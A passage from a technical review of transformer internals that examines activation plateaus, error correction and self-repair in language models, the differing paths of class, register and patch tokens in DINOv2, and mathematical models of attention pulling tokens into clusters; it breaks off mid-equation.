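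Their account of similar prompts is less convincing. Prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "mist" or "dust," gave nearly straight curves, which they take as evidence that both vectors lie in one stable region. But untrained models, which have no stable regions, also give straight curves. Dividing the distances by D(1) hides the difference between the two cases, because it scales a tiny change in output to the same height as a large one. The undivided distances would show whether the output stayed almost constant.

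In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found plateaus around vectors that the model had produced, but not around random points drawn from the same distribution. Both kinds of vector pass through the same layers, so the robustness depends on where the vector starts. This dependence would be hard to explain by dilution, which works from any starting point.

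Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward steps. The curves sharpened gradually from layer to layer. The amount of sharpening depended mainly on how many layers lay between the disturbance and the measurement, though early layers contributed somewhat more. They then replaced the outputs of either the attention steps or the feed-forward steps with their averages over the whole line between the two prompts. Averaging the attention outputs changed the curves little, but averaging the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely. A plateau in this model therefore requires feed-forward updates that differ between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, so dilution alone cannot explain it.

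They also tested a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, and its curves were almost identical. Plateaus therefore don't require normalisation. It could still contribute to them in ordinary models, because the variant started from a model trained with normalisation and may have learned to produce the same effect in another way.

Plateaus can appear even if small disturbances don't shrink. Shinkle and Heimersheim measure the distance to the first prompt's output as a share of the summed distances to both prompts' outputs. If a point starts at a distance of 1 from the first output and 3 from the second, its share is 25 per cent. If later layers move it to distances of 2 and 38, the share falls to 5 per cent and the plateau looks flatter, although the distance from the first output has doubled. Plateaus therefore show that small disturbances matter little compared with large ones,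 but a basin in the sense of contraction requires small disturbances to shrink.

### Directions that matter more than random noise

The size of a disturbance is only part of the story. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions while keeping the vector's length constant. They rotated it by an angle α:

x̃ = cos α · x + sin α · |x| · v

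where v is a direction at right angles to x. Some directions represented concepts. For gender, they averaged the difference between the vectors of matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They usually made the rotation at layer 2 and measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors at the second-to-last layer.

Their test compares two concept directions with mixtures of the two. After adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, they use an exponent p to describe how large a mixture must be to leave the plateau. At p = 2, the mixture leaves at the same size as the pure directions, and at higher values it has to be larger. In Gemma-2-9B, concept directions had a mean p of 2.42 and a median of 2.30, while random directions averaged 2.03. The p for concept directions was also above 2 in five other models.

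The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, the sine of the rotation angle has to be only about 5 per cent larger for an even mixture than for either concept alone. In a toy network with known feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and rotating the directions away from the true ones lowered it towards 2. The language-model figures may therefore be too low because the concept directions are imperfect.

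Dilution affects all directions perpendicular to the vector equally, so it cannot favour concepts over their mixtures. The result requires a learned response, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not claim that the plateaus themselves must come from error correction. They mention broad basins of attraction as an alternative, and also the possibility that the model's ordinary vectors lie on a lower-dimensional surface and that the layers return slightly displaced vectors to it.

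These results limit what tests with Gaussian noise can show about DINOv2. Random noise spreads over all 1,536 dimensions, and most of it probably points in directions that the network uses little. A token could recover from such noise but not from an equally large push towards the vector of another class, which is the more relevant test for class-dependent basins.

### Following an injected direction

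Plateau experiments mostly compare outputs. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) instead follows the disturbance from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 8B, after adding a vector that represents a concept to the tokens of a sentence. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors returned towards 1. Dilution could do that, but the experiment also measured how much of the error still pointed along the injected vector v:

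projection = (x̃(ℓ) − x(ℓ)) · v / |v|

This number decayed exponentially. The formula does not divide by the running vector's length, so dilution cannot explain the decay. The later layers must have either cancelled that part of the error or turned it into error in other directions. For example, an error that changes from (1, 0) to (0.1, 2) loses 90 per cent of its projection on the first axis while its length about doubles. Measuring the full length of the error, |x̃(ℓ) − x(ℓ)|, would distinguish the two cases.

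Evidence suggests that the disturbance left traces in another token. In a version of the task with five sentences, one sentence was disturbed by an injection at layer 2. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads of the final token increased their attention most to that sentence. A readout of the final token's vector identified the disturbed sentence in 28 per cent of cases at layer 4 and 72 per cent by layer 20, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. So the injected direction faded while information about the injection built up in the final token. Because a transformer's state includes all its tokens, the recovery of one token does not show that the whole system has recovered.

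*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a stronger recovery. In ten language models, an intervention about an eighth of the way through the network rotated one component of the residual stream by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, the component was within 0.19 to 1.72 degrees of its original direction in the seven dense models, which use all their feed-forward weights for every token. Recovery was weaker in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks. With more varied prompts, the component in the largest of the three was still up to about 30 degrees off.

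These are angles, so dilution remains possible. If the error stayed the same length and ended at right angles to the component, the component would have to grow about 50-fold to bring the angle down to 1.72 degrees, and about 470-fold to bring it down to 0.19. Growth near 470-fold would be surprising, so some active correction seems likely, but the component's length at both layers would show whether it occurred. The mixture-of-experts result suggests that error might also persist because a disturbed token goes to different feed-forward networks, although the measurement does not show whether this happened.

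### Self-repair after removing a component

Removing part of a network is another kind of disturbance. Language models often lose less than the removed part seemed to contribute, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example using logits, the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of the next token. An early component adds x to one logit, and a later component that responds to it subtracts 0.7x, leaving a net gain of 0.3x. If the first component is removed, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The paper calls this anti-erasure and found it in small sets of feed-forward neurons.

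Anti-erasure is a form of active correction. If a change in the earlier component's output would lower the logit by x, the later component reduces the drop to 0.3x. Contraction needs this kind of damping, but the logit does not fully return to its original value. The later component also responds to something the model normally produces, so it may do nothing about random noise.

Normalisation can produce self-repair without any such response. If a component and the rest of the network contribute the same vector, removing the component halves the sum but keeps its direction, so the normalised output does not change. *Explorations of Self-Repair* replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, measured the contribution of layer normalisation separately, and found a significant effect. An experiment that records only the final logit would count both mechanisms as repair.

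Other experiments corrupt the input and test whether the model restores the missing context. To find the responsible heads, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces their learned attention weights with equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones. The heads still mix information between tokens but no longer favor some tokens over others, so any recovery that depended on this selectivity would weaken. The same intervention could show whether a disturbed DINOv2 patch recovers by drawing on undisturbed patches.

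### Controls for the DINOv2 test

A first improvement would be to scale the noise to the vector's length at every layer where it is added. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do this by rotating every vector by the same angle α. Early and late noise then start at the same size in the layers' normalised inputs.

The vector continues to grow after the noise enters, so the analysis also has to allow for dilution. If θ is the final angle, the following ratio estimates how the layers changed the length of the error:

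G = (tan θ / tan α) · |x(L)| / |x(ℓ)|

Pure dilution gives G = 1. If the vector is rotated by 5 degrees when it has reached half its final length, dilution alone predicts a final angle of 2.5 degrees. A final angle of 1 degree gives G = 0.4, so the layers have removed 60 per cent of the error. A final angle of 4 degrees gives G = 1.6, so the layers have enlarged the error by 60 per cent, even though the angle has shrunk from 5 degrees.

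Replaying recorded updates would give the dilution baseline directly. Researchers would first run the image undisturbed and save every update, along with the mean and spread that each normalisation step computes. They would then compare three disturbed runs:

| Disturbed run | What can reduce the angle |
|---|---|
| Add the saved updates | Dilution |
| Recompute the updates, using the saved means and spreads | Dilution and active correction |
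| Recompute everything | Dilution, active correction and changes in normalisation |

The first run fixes the updates, so the error's length cannot change. If the second run ends closer to the undisturbed path than the first does, the layers have corrected part of the error. Any further difference in the third run comes from how the disturbance changes the normalisation.

The earlier controls for the plotted paths (states from an image of another class, and untrained weights) would also apply here. Tracking the error in every token would show whether the disturbance had disappeared or only moved to other tokens.

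## How class, register and patch tokens move differently

Each layer of a vision transformer applies the same weights to every token, so two tokens with identical vectors would receive identical updates. Differences in how tokens move therefore come from their starting vectors and from what earlier layers have added to them.

The tokens also have different roles. Patch tokens start with local information and have to keep it, whereas the class token has to gather all its information about the image through attention. No training objective applies to the registers' final state, so they could stop changing early without direct penalty.

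### Angular speed in DINOv2 Giant

Jacobs and colleagues measured each token's angular speed s_ℓ in DINOv2 Giant, the angle between its directions at successive layers, and averaged it by token type. Registers turned slowly and steadily, patch tokens turned at intermediate speeds, and the class token turned sharply in the late layers. After the early layers, the speed also varied least for registers. The γ curves level off in a matching order, first for registers and last for the class token.

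Registers turn slowly, but their angular speed may be a poor measure of how much their content changes. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) examined the registers of Giant one layer before the end. The same register had the longest vector for every image, about ten times longer than any other token's. Its vectors for different images had an average cosine of 0.9989, because a few huge coordinates dominated them. Only about 0.1 per cent of the squared length therefore varied from image to image. If a layer replaced that entire part, and with it everything the register stores about the image, with something perpendicular and left the rest alone, the register would turn by just 2.7 degrees.

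Layer normalisation shrinks the vector's oversized coordinates before the next layer's attention. Lappe and Giese tested what the registers contribute by restricting the class token's attention in the last layer to either registers or patches. In DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base, attention to the patches alone almost reproduced the normal output. In Giant, attention to the registers alone came closer. For one image in Giant, the patch-only output had a cosine of −0.0092 with the normal output, so the two were practically unrelated. The registers must therefore carry information about the image, despite looking nearly constant. Measuring angular speed after normalisation would show whether that information settles early too.

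It is less certain what kind of information registers hold. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* created registers in models trained without them by activating a small set of feed-forward neurons at an added token. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) compared such registers with class tokens and averaged patch tokens on 1,000 images. It concluded that registers hold smooth information about the whole scene that differs from what the other tokens hold. Colour tone and lighting would be examples, and a network could plausibly extract these in its early layers. That would help explain why registers settle first, but the comparison did not track registers across layers.

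### The late turn of the class token

The late turn varies with model size. Lappe and Giese measured γ, the cosine with the last layer, for the class token in four DINOv2 models without registers. In Small, Base and Large, γ stayed low and then jumped at the last layer. In Giant, it rose more smoothly and was already high one layer before the end.

This seems to conflict with the sharp late turn that Jacobs and colleagues found in Giant, but their version of the model had registers, which may have changed the class token's path. The two results are also compatible if the turn happens a few layers before the end, because a high γ at the second-to-last layer limits only the final step. One layer of Base covers the same fraction of the network's depth as 3.3 layers of Giant, so a turn that takes one layer in Base could take three or four in Giant.

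The class vector entering Giant's last layer was also much longer than the contribution that attention added from the patches, so dilution may partly explain the smooth finish.

In the smaller models, the class token had clearly not settled before the output. This agrees with the large loss of accuracy that Cannistraci and colleagues found when they replaced the last layer of DINOv2-Small with a matrix. It also makes the flat γ curves of Giant harder to combine with the evidence from shared blocks, because those blocks imitate Base, where the class token probably makes its largest turn in the final layer.

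Training could explain the turn, since DINOv2's objective acts on the final class token. If so, a supervised classifier that predicts from the class token should also show a late turn, while a model whose loss ignores that token might not. The available evidence is indirect.

Byra and colleagues studied a supervised transformer that applies one block 12 times. They used the gradients of the classification loss to estimate how much each component of the shared weights mattered at each step, separately for class and patch tokens. The ranking of components stayed fairly stable for patch tokens but changed strongly for the class token, most of all around steps 8 and 9 in the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. The network thus processes the class token differently in late steps, but the token's direction need not change much.

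MAE is at the other extreme. It learns by reconstructing hidden patches, and its loss leaves out the class token. *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) found that most of the MAE representations it tested classified images at about chance level, while those of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did very well. There is therefore no obvious reason for MAE's final class token to turn towards a summary of the image.

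*Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compared the class token with the average of the patch tokens for identifying bird species. In DINOv2, the class token gave 89.5 per cent accuracy and the averaged patches gave 68.6. The two were about equal in a supervised vision transformer, and the averaged patches did better in BEiT, which also learned by predicting hidden patches. So how much useful information a network concentrates in its class token depends on how it was trained. Plotting the angular speed of MAE's class token would be a more direct test, because a sharp late turn there could not come from a class-token objective.

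### Jumps in speed at phase boundaries

Jacobs and colleagues drew the phase boundaries over the speed curves and found that speeds changed abruptly at the boundaries and were nearly stable between them. They interpret this as a switch to a new map at each boundary.

Part of the agreement follows from how the boundaries are chosen. The procedure divides the layers using a matrix of cosine similarities, which already reflects the speeds because its entries for neighbouring layers are averages of cos s_ℓ. Suppose a token turns by 10 degrees at every step through six layers, except for a turn of 50 degrees between layers 3 and 4. The best division into two segments is then layers 1–3 and 4–6, with a score of 1.96 against 1.79 for the next best. The procedure puts the boundary at the large turn whatever the layers compute, so a plot of the speeds would show a spike there.

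The objection is weaker for the class token and the registers. Patches make up 256 of the 261 tokens, so if the matrix gives every token equal weight, the class token could turn at any depth without moving a boundary. If its speed still jumps where the patches' speed does, different kinds of token change their behaviour at the same depth. Researchers could test this fairly by computing the boundaries from patches alone and comparing the class token's jumps at those boundaries with its jumps elsewhere.

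Nearly constant speeds within a phase also fit poorly with attraction to a fixed direction, and look more like steady turning. In system A of the toy example, which moves a point halfway to its target each time, every step is half as long as the one before. Speeds should likewise fall during a phase that pulls tokens towards a fixed direction, then jump when the next phase begins. Pappone and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in the step lengths of their looped language model.

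### Coherence among patch tokens

Angular speed records how far a token turns but not which way. To find out whether tokens turn together, Jacobs and colleagues computed the change in direction of each token i, Δ_i = x̂_i(ℓ+1) − x̂_i(ℓ), and compared it with the mean change Δ̄ over all N tokens. Coherence is the average cosine between the two:

κ_ℓ = (1/N) · Σ_i (Δ_i · Δ̄) / (|Δ_i| |Δ̄|)

The coherence κ is 1 if all the updates point the same way. For 256 tokens with unrelated updates, its expected value is about 0.06 rather than 0, because each token contributes to the mean. If the updates are equally long, the average cosine between pairs of them is roughly κ², so at a coherence of 0.7, two typical updates are still about 60 degrees apart.

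Coherence among the patch tokens of DINOv2 Giant rose sharply and peaked late in the network. Jacobs and colleagues compare this to a mean-field effect in physics, where each particle responds to the average of all the others. They also describe the patches as converging rapidly towards their mean direction.

Coherence cannot establish that convergence, because it compares movements and not positions. Suppose points are spread around a globe of radius 1, at a height of 0.3 below the plane of the equator, and each moves straight up to 0.3 above it. All the updates are identical, so coherence is 1, yet the points are exactly as far apart as before. If points spread around a ring at a height of 0.8 all move to the north pole instead, they end in the same place, but coherence is only 0.32 because their sideways movements cancel in the mean.

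Convergence can be measured directly by comparing the patch tokens with one another at each layer. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for video models by averaging the cosine similarity between all pairs of different patch tokens after normalisation. If this average rose along with coherence in DINOv2, the patches would be converging as well as moving together.

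High coherence could also come from a vector that the late layers add to every patch in every image. Subtracting the average update over many images before computing κ would remove this vector and leave the movement that depends on the image.

### How class and patch tokens affect each other

Patches could also move together because they all take in information from the same class token. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) traced this flow through the 24-layer DINOv2-Large on 100 photographs to find the origin of the abnormally long patch vectors that registers were designed to prevent. They selected background patches that received more attention from the final class token than any patch showing an object.

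Around layers 13 to 15, these outliers began to direct unusually much attention to the class token, up to 40 per cent of their total at layer 15. Their vectors lengthened sharply only from about layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20. To test whether the early attention caused the later changes, Ma and colleagues capped the share of attention that any patch could give the class token and redistributed the rest among the other tokens:

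| Highest share allowed | Length of outliers | Length of other background patches | Class token's attention to outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 523 | 54 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.12 |

The steady decline is good evidence that information from the class token helps create the outliers. It isn't the only cause, because the outliers remain two and a half times as long as other background patches even when the cap is zero. Ma and colleagues report broadly similar trends in Giant. In trajectory studies, averaging over patch tokens in a model without registers therefore mixes two populations, one of which changes course halfway through the network.

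The same intervention could test whether patches move together because they all absorb the class vector. If they do, coherence should fall when patches can no longer attend to the class token. If coherence stays high, the shared movement must come from the patches themselves, the registers or the feed-forward steps.

*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between class and patch tokens as friction. In DINOv2-Large, attention made the two markedly more similar, and the normalisation before the next attention step brought their cosine similarity back to nearly zero. Normalisation can do this because it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and class and patch tokens have their largest values in different coordinates, with less overlap in deeper layers. The effect also appeared in DeiT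 III, a supervised model, so it does not depend on DINOv2's training. It was strongest in the first layers and near the end, where the class token makes its late turn.

Marouani and colleagues then trained models with separate weights for the class token. Using separate normalisation throughout the network and separate attention projections in the first third of the layers raised the average segmentation score from 64.5 to 66.6. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 85.4 to 85.2 per cent. In another comparison, separate weights improved segmentation when used in the first half of the network, but not when used in the second half. The late layers can apparently use the same weights to turn the class token sharply and move the patches coherently.

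Long training can bring class and patch tokens closer together. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that the developers of DINOv3 saw the cosine between the class token and the patch outputs rise over training while the patches lost local information. They responded with a loss on the dot products between all pairs of patches, which preserves the relations between patches while letting the vectors themselves change. A network can therefore lose local detail because its patches drift towards a common direction, and measuring coherence alone would not identify this change.

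### Why patch paths are harder to simplify

Segmentation results suggest that a simpler network can't easily imitate the late patch updates, even if those updates largely share one direction. The table compares the scores of several simplified networks on ImageNet classification and ADE20k segmentation, with losses given as percentages of the original model's score.

| Simplified network | Original | ImageNet | Loss (%) | ADE20k | Loss (%) |
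|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | DINOv2-Base | 81.2 | 3.9 | 39.6 | 16.6 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | DINOv2-Base | 83.0 | 1.8 | 43.0 | 9.5 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | DINOv2-Base | 83.2 | 1.5 | 43.6 | 8.2 |
| One plain block | DINOv2-Base | 79.4 | 6.0 | 39.7 | 16.4 |
| One block, 8 feed-forward networks | DINOv2-Base | 83.9 | 0.7 | 45.8 | 3.6 |
| Raptor, 6 blocks | DINOv2-Base | 84.0 | 0.7 | 44.2 | 6.6 |
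| 6 fused layers | DINOv2-Base | 84.2 | 0.5 | 42.9 | 9.3 |
| Raptor, 6 blocks | DINOv3-Base | 84.6 | 0.7 | 49.1 | 10.6 |
| 6 fused layers | DINOv3-Base | 84.4 | 0.9 | 47.4 | 13.7 |

The first three rows come from Jacobs and colleagues, the next two from Bulat and colleagues and the last four from Tomar and colleagues, whose baselines differ slightly. Segmentation drops more than classification in every row. Raptor beats DINOv2-Small on ImageNet with two blocks, but falls short of Small's 44.6 on ADE20k even with four. Six blocks lose 5.8 points of segmentation on DINOv3, compared with 3.1 on DINOv2, and six fused layers lose 7.5, compared with 4.4.

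Patches can move coherently and still be segmented poorly, because segmentation depends on the differences between patches. If the updates are equally long, the shared direction accounts for about κ² of their squared length, where κ is the coherence. At a coherence of 0.8, 64 per cent is shared and 36 per cent lies in directions that differ between patches. An imitation could therefore reproduce the shared movement well and still blur the differences between a chair and the wall behind it.

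The two benchmarks also differ in how much error they tolerate. The ImageNet classifier used by Jacobs and colleagues receives the class token and the average of all patch tokens. If the errors in 256 patches are independent, averaging reduces them to a sixteenth of their size, whereas the segmentation classifier receives each patch with its full error. Raptor's training also gave the class token extra weight, which may have made the patch tokens less accurate. The larger losses on ADE20k therefore do not prove that patch tokens follow more complicated paths.

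The losses are smaller in depth estimation, which predicts the distance to every pixel. Raptor with four blocks had an error 5 per cent higher than DINOv2-Base's. In tests by Bulat and colleagues, the single block with eight feed-forward networks had a slightly lower error than the original, 0.554 metres against 0.567. Raptor's evaluation did not test the patch tokens alone, because the classifier for this task also received the class token. Still, a simplified network can evidently preserve some kinds of spatial information.

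Repeating layers, as Raptor does, may work better than fusing them for segmentation. With six distinct layers, the two methods differ by at most 0.2 points on ImageNet classification, but Raptor leads on ADE20k segmentation by 1.3 points for DINOv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. Tomar and colleagues suggest that Raptor follows the patches more faithfully because it mixes information between tokens 12 times, while the fused network does so only six times. However, Raptor was also trained to match every intermediate layer, whereas the fused network was trained to match only the ends of the phases. Training Raptor on only those end points would show whether its advantage comes from the extra attention steps or the extra training targets.

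## Why attention can pull tokens together

Attention could explain the coherent late motion of DINOv2's patch tokens. It gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens, and if every token moves towards such an average, the tokens should gather. Mathematicians have modelled this process and proved theorems about it, and the model's predictions can be compared with the measurements in DINOv2.

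### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a particle on the unit sphere and depth as continuous time. Token i is a unit vector x_i that moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i [ (1/Z_i) Σ_j exp(β Qx_i · Kx_j) V x_j ]

Z_i = Σ_k exp(β Qx_i · Kx_k)

Both sums run over all n tokens. Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices. The dot product of Qx_i and Kx_j measures how well token j matches what token i looks for, and Vx_j is what token j passes on. The number β sets how strongly attention favours the best matches. At β = 0 all tokens get equal weight. Dividing by Z_i makes the weights add up to 1. P_i removes the part of the average that points along x_i itself:

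P_i y = y − (x_i · y) x_i

Only the sideways part remains, so the token turns without changing length. This stands in for normalisation.

Most of the theorems assume Q, K and V are the identity matrix. Each token then attends most to its nearest neighbours and moves towards them. Some also cover a simpler version of the model that divides by n instead of Z_i.

The model leaves out the feed-forward steps, multiple attention heads, differences between layers and the learned gains of layer normalisation. Some of these omissions matter less in ALBERT, a language model that repeats one block. Geshkovski and colleagues found that the gains in its XLarge version were nearly constant, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008. Leaving out the feed-forward steps is more serious, and the researchers consider those steps too difficult to analyse with current methods.

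With identity matrices, the following quantity never decreases:

E = (1/(2βn²)) Σ_i Σ_j exp(β x_i · x_j)

E is largest when all tokens coincide, which is why they tend to gather. If the value matrix V is minus the identity, the tokens repel one another and E decreases instead, so whether attention pulls tokens together depends on V.

### Two tokens

Let c be the cosine between two tokens. In the simpler version with identity matrices, the first token moves according to

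dx_1/dt = ½ P_1(e^β x_1 + e^(βc) x_2) = ½ e^(βc) (x_2 − c x_1)

The token's attention to itself drops out because P_1 removes it. The second token follows the same equation with the indices swapped, so the product rule gives

dc/dt = (dx_1/dt) · x_2 + x_1 · (dx_2/dt) = e^(βc) (1 − c²)

The right-hand side is positive unless c is 1 or −1, so the tokens approach each other unless they already coincide or point in exactly opposite directions. If β = 0 and the tokens start at right angles, the solution is c = tanh t. At times 1, 2 and 3, the cosine is 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, so the angle between the tokens is 40, 15 and 6 degrees.

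When the weights add up to 1, as they do in a real transformer, the equation becomes

dc/dt = 2e^(βc) (1 − c²) / (e^β + e^(βc))

The two versions are identical at β = 0, but increasing β has opposite effects on them. The table shows how long tokens that start at right angles take to reach a cosine of 0.99. The last column uses an equation that Geshkovski and colleagues derived for any number of tokens that start mutually perpendicular and stay at equal angles to one another as they gather.

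| β | Two tokens, dividing by n | Two tokens, dividing by Z | 256 tokens, dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 465 | 53 |

At β = 9, each of two perpendicular tokens gives the other a weight of only about 0.0001. It gives the rest to itself, which does not move it. With 256 such tokens, each gives about 3 per cent of its weight to the other 255 combined, so the tokens gather faster. One unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer whose attention update is as long as the token's vector.

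### One cluster in the end, several on the way

With identity matrices, any β ≥ 0 and at least three dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of tokens converges to a single point. The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have probability zero. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reports that a later proof covered the remaining cases for tokens on a circle. Because the same rule applies for unlimited time, the set of states in which all tokens coincide is an attractor in the strict sense.

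Geshkovski and colleagues also proved that tokens converge exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere, provided V is the identity. Q and K can be anything. Randomly placed tokens meet the starting condition whenever there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, as in DINOv2 Giant, which has 1,536 dimensions and 261 tokens. But the guaranteed speed is very low. Once n tokens are within 60 degrees of their meeting point, the largest gap, measured as 1 minus the cosine, shrinks by a factor of e at least once every 2n·e^(2β) units of time. For 261 tokens and β = 1, that is about 3,900 units, whereas perpendicular tokens need only about five to gather. The theorem is therefore too weak to show whether 40 layers are enough.

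For large β, tokens form several clusters long before they merge into a single point. Two tight clusters of equal size move like two single tokens, so at β = 9 two such clusters at right angles take about 465 units to merge. Rigollet summarises a general result that well-separated groups of tokens each contract in a time proportional to β, and that the resulting clusters then last for a time that grows exponentially with β. Mathematicians call such long-lived but temporary states metastable.

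Rigollet also describes two results by Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi. The first is that clusters form when small irregularities in an almost uniform arrangement grow into a regular pattern, and β determines the number of clusters. The second is that when β is very large, the two closest clusters merge while the others stay almost still, then the next two merge, and so on.

The model with identity matrices is equivalent to blurring mean-shift, an older clustering algorithm. This algorithm smooths the points into a density, moves each point uphill towards a peak and then recomputes the density. The smoothing width is about 1/√β radians, which is 19 degrees at β = 9 and 7 degrees at β = 64. Sharper attention (larger β) therefore leaves more separate peaks and produces more clusters.

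In *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026) proved for more general matrices that, when β is large and there are many tokens, the tokens quickly concentrate on a projection of their starting arrangement and stay there for a moderate time. The query, key and value matrices determine this projection. It can preserve some differences between tokens, so rapid concentration does not have to make them all alike.

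### Masking, value matrices and normalisation

Most language models use causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that, with this masking and V as the identity, all tokens converge to the first token's initial position from almost every starting arrangement, whatever Q, K and β are. The first token attends only to itself and never moves, the second moves towards the first, and the others follow in turn. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. DINOv2 does not use causal masking, so it has no token that is restricted to attending only to itself.

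Other value matrices can move a token even when it attends only to itself. The token then follows dx/dt = P(Vx), which usually turns it towards the directions in which V has its largest eigenvalue. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that the final arrangement depends on V but not on Q or K. If the largest eigenvalue is positive and belongs to a single direction, they expect the tokens to end at two opposite points on that axis. If it is negative, they expect two loose clouds. Some attention heads in trained ALBERT have value matrices whose largest eigenvalue is negative. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), which studies partly random motion, includes both merging and ending at opposite points among the outcomes it defines for two tokens.

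A value matrix can therefore turn many patches in the same direction even without attraction between them, so high coherence in DINOv2 does not by itself show that its patches attract one another.

The position of normalisation affects how fast tokens come together. The original transformer normalises after each step, whereas DINOv2 normalises before it and lets the running vectors grow. Rigollet compared the two for tokens at equal angles to one another and found that the gap 1 − c shrinks like e^(−2t) when normalisation comes after the step, but only like 1/t² when it comes before.

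The slower rate is the result of dilution. When the tokens are close together, the attention output points almost along each token, so the token's length r grows by about 1 per unit of time. The gap ε = 1 − c then follows

dε/dt ≈ −2ε/r ≈ −2ε/t

whose solution is proportional to 1/t². Between times 10 and 40 the gap shrinks 16-fold, compared with a factor of e^60 if the vectors had kept their length. However, the calculation assumes updates of fixed size. In the 12-layer self-supervised vision models that Tomar and colleagues measured, the late updates were longer than the accumulated vectors, so dilution may slow the tokens less there.

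### Attention without residual connections

Tokens become alike much faster if attention's output replaces their vectors instead of being added to them. Suppose each layer replaces the vectors of two tokens with mixtures, each made of 70 per cent of the token's own vector and 30 per cent of the other's. The sum of the two vectors stays the same, but their difference shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size at every layer. After ten layers, about a ten-thousandth of the original difference remains.

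With a residual connection, each token adds this average to its old vector. The sum of the two vectors doubles at every layer, and their difference grows by a factor of 1.4. The ratio of the difference to the sum still shrinks, but only to 70 per cent of its previous value at each layer, so 2.8 per cent of the original ratio remains after ten layers. Over the same ten layers, the absolute distance between the vectors grows to 29 times its starting value.

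The same argument works for more tokens as long as every attention weight stays above some fixed positive value. The tokens then converge exponentially fast, and the matrix whose rows are the tokens approaches rank 1. This is called rank collapse, and it refers to the rank of the tokens, not of their updates. Karagodin and colleagues cite a proof by Wu and colleagues (2023) that tokens cluster when there are no residual connections. They also cite a paper by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) whose title says that pure attention "loses rank doubly exponentially with depth". This faster rate is plausible because as tokens become more alike, their attention weights become more equal, which speeds up the averaging.

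Sharp attention can prevent this. Rigollet considers one attention layer with an identity value matrix, applied to n tokens whose pairwise cosine is ρ, with β = γ log n. As n grows, the outputs all point the same way if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and keep the cosine ρ if γ is above it. Exactly at the threshold, their cosine is 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ). For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2, and the cosine there is 0.8. With 261 tokens, the threshold would be at β ≈ 11, although the result is exact only for infinitely many tokens.

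### What training changes

ALBERT is the trained model closest to the theory because it uses the same weights at every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues passed one Wikipedia paragraph through the XLarge version and computed the cosine between every pair of tokens. More and more of the cosines moved towards 1 as the paragraph passed through the model's 24 layers, and the effect was stronger when they ran the block for 48 layers.

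Training can also keep tokens apart. When GPT-2 Large has random weights scaled to the size of its trained ones, most pairs of tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer, and the energy E rises steadily. With the trained weights, neither happens. A smaller trained ALBERT keeps its tokens apart for the 12 layers used in training, but if the block keeps running, they all coincide by around layer 20.

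The trained models still form clusters, but these are smaller and more numerous than those in the random models. About half the tokens belong to a cluster. Texts of a few hundred tokens contain around 50 clusters, counting those with only two tokens.

These results are consistent with attention pulling tokens together and training counteracting the pull. But attention may not be the only cause of the collapse in the random models. Random feed-forward steps can add a similar vector to every token, which raises all the cosines without any attraction between tokens. Running the random network without attention would show how much of the collapse remains.

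Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, added a trainable feed-forward part to the particle model. They kept the attention weights fixed, added a little random noise and penalised large feed-forward weights. For a network of depth T, they proved that with the best possible feed-forward weights the energy gap between the tokens and a clustered state satisfies

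Δ(t) ≤ C (e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

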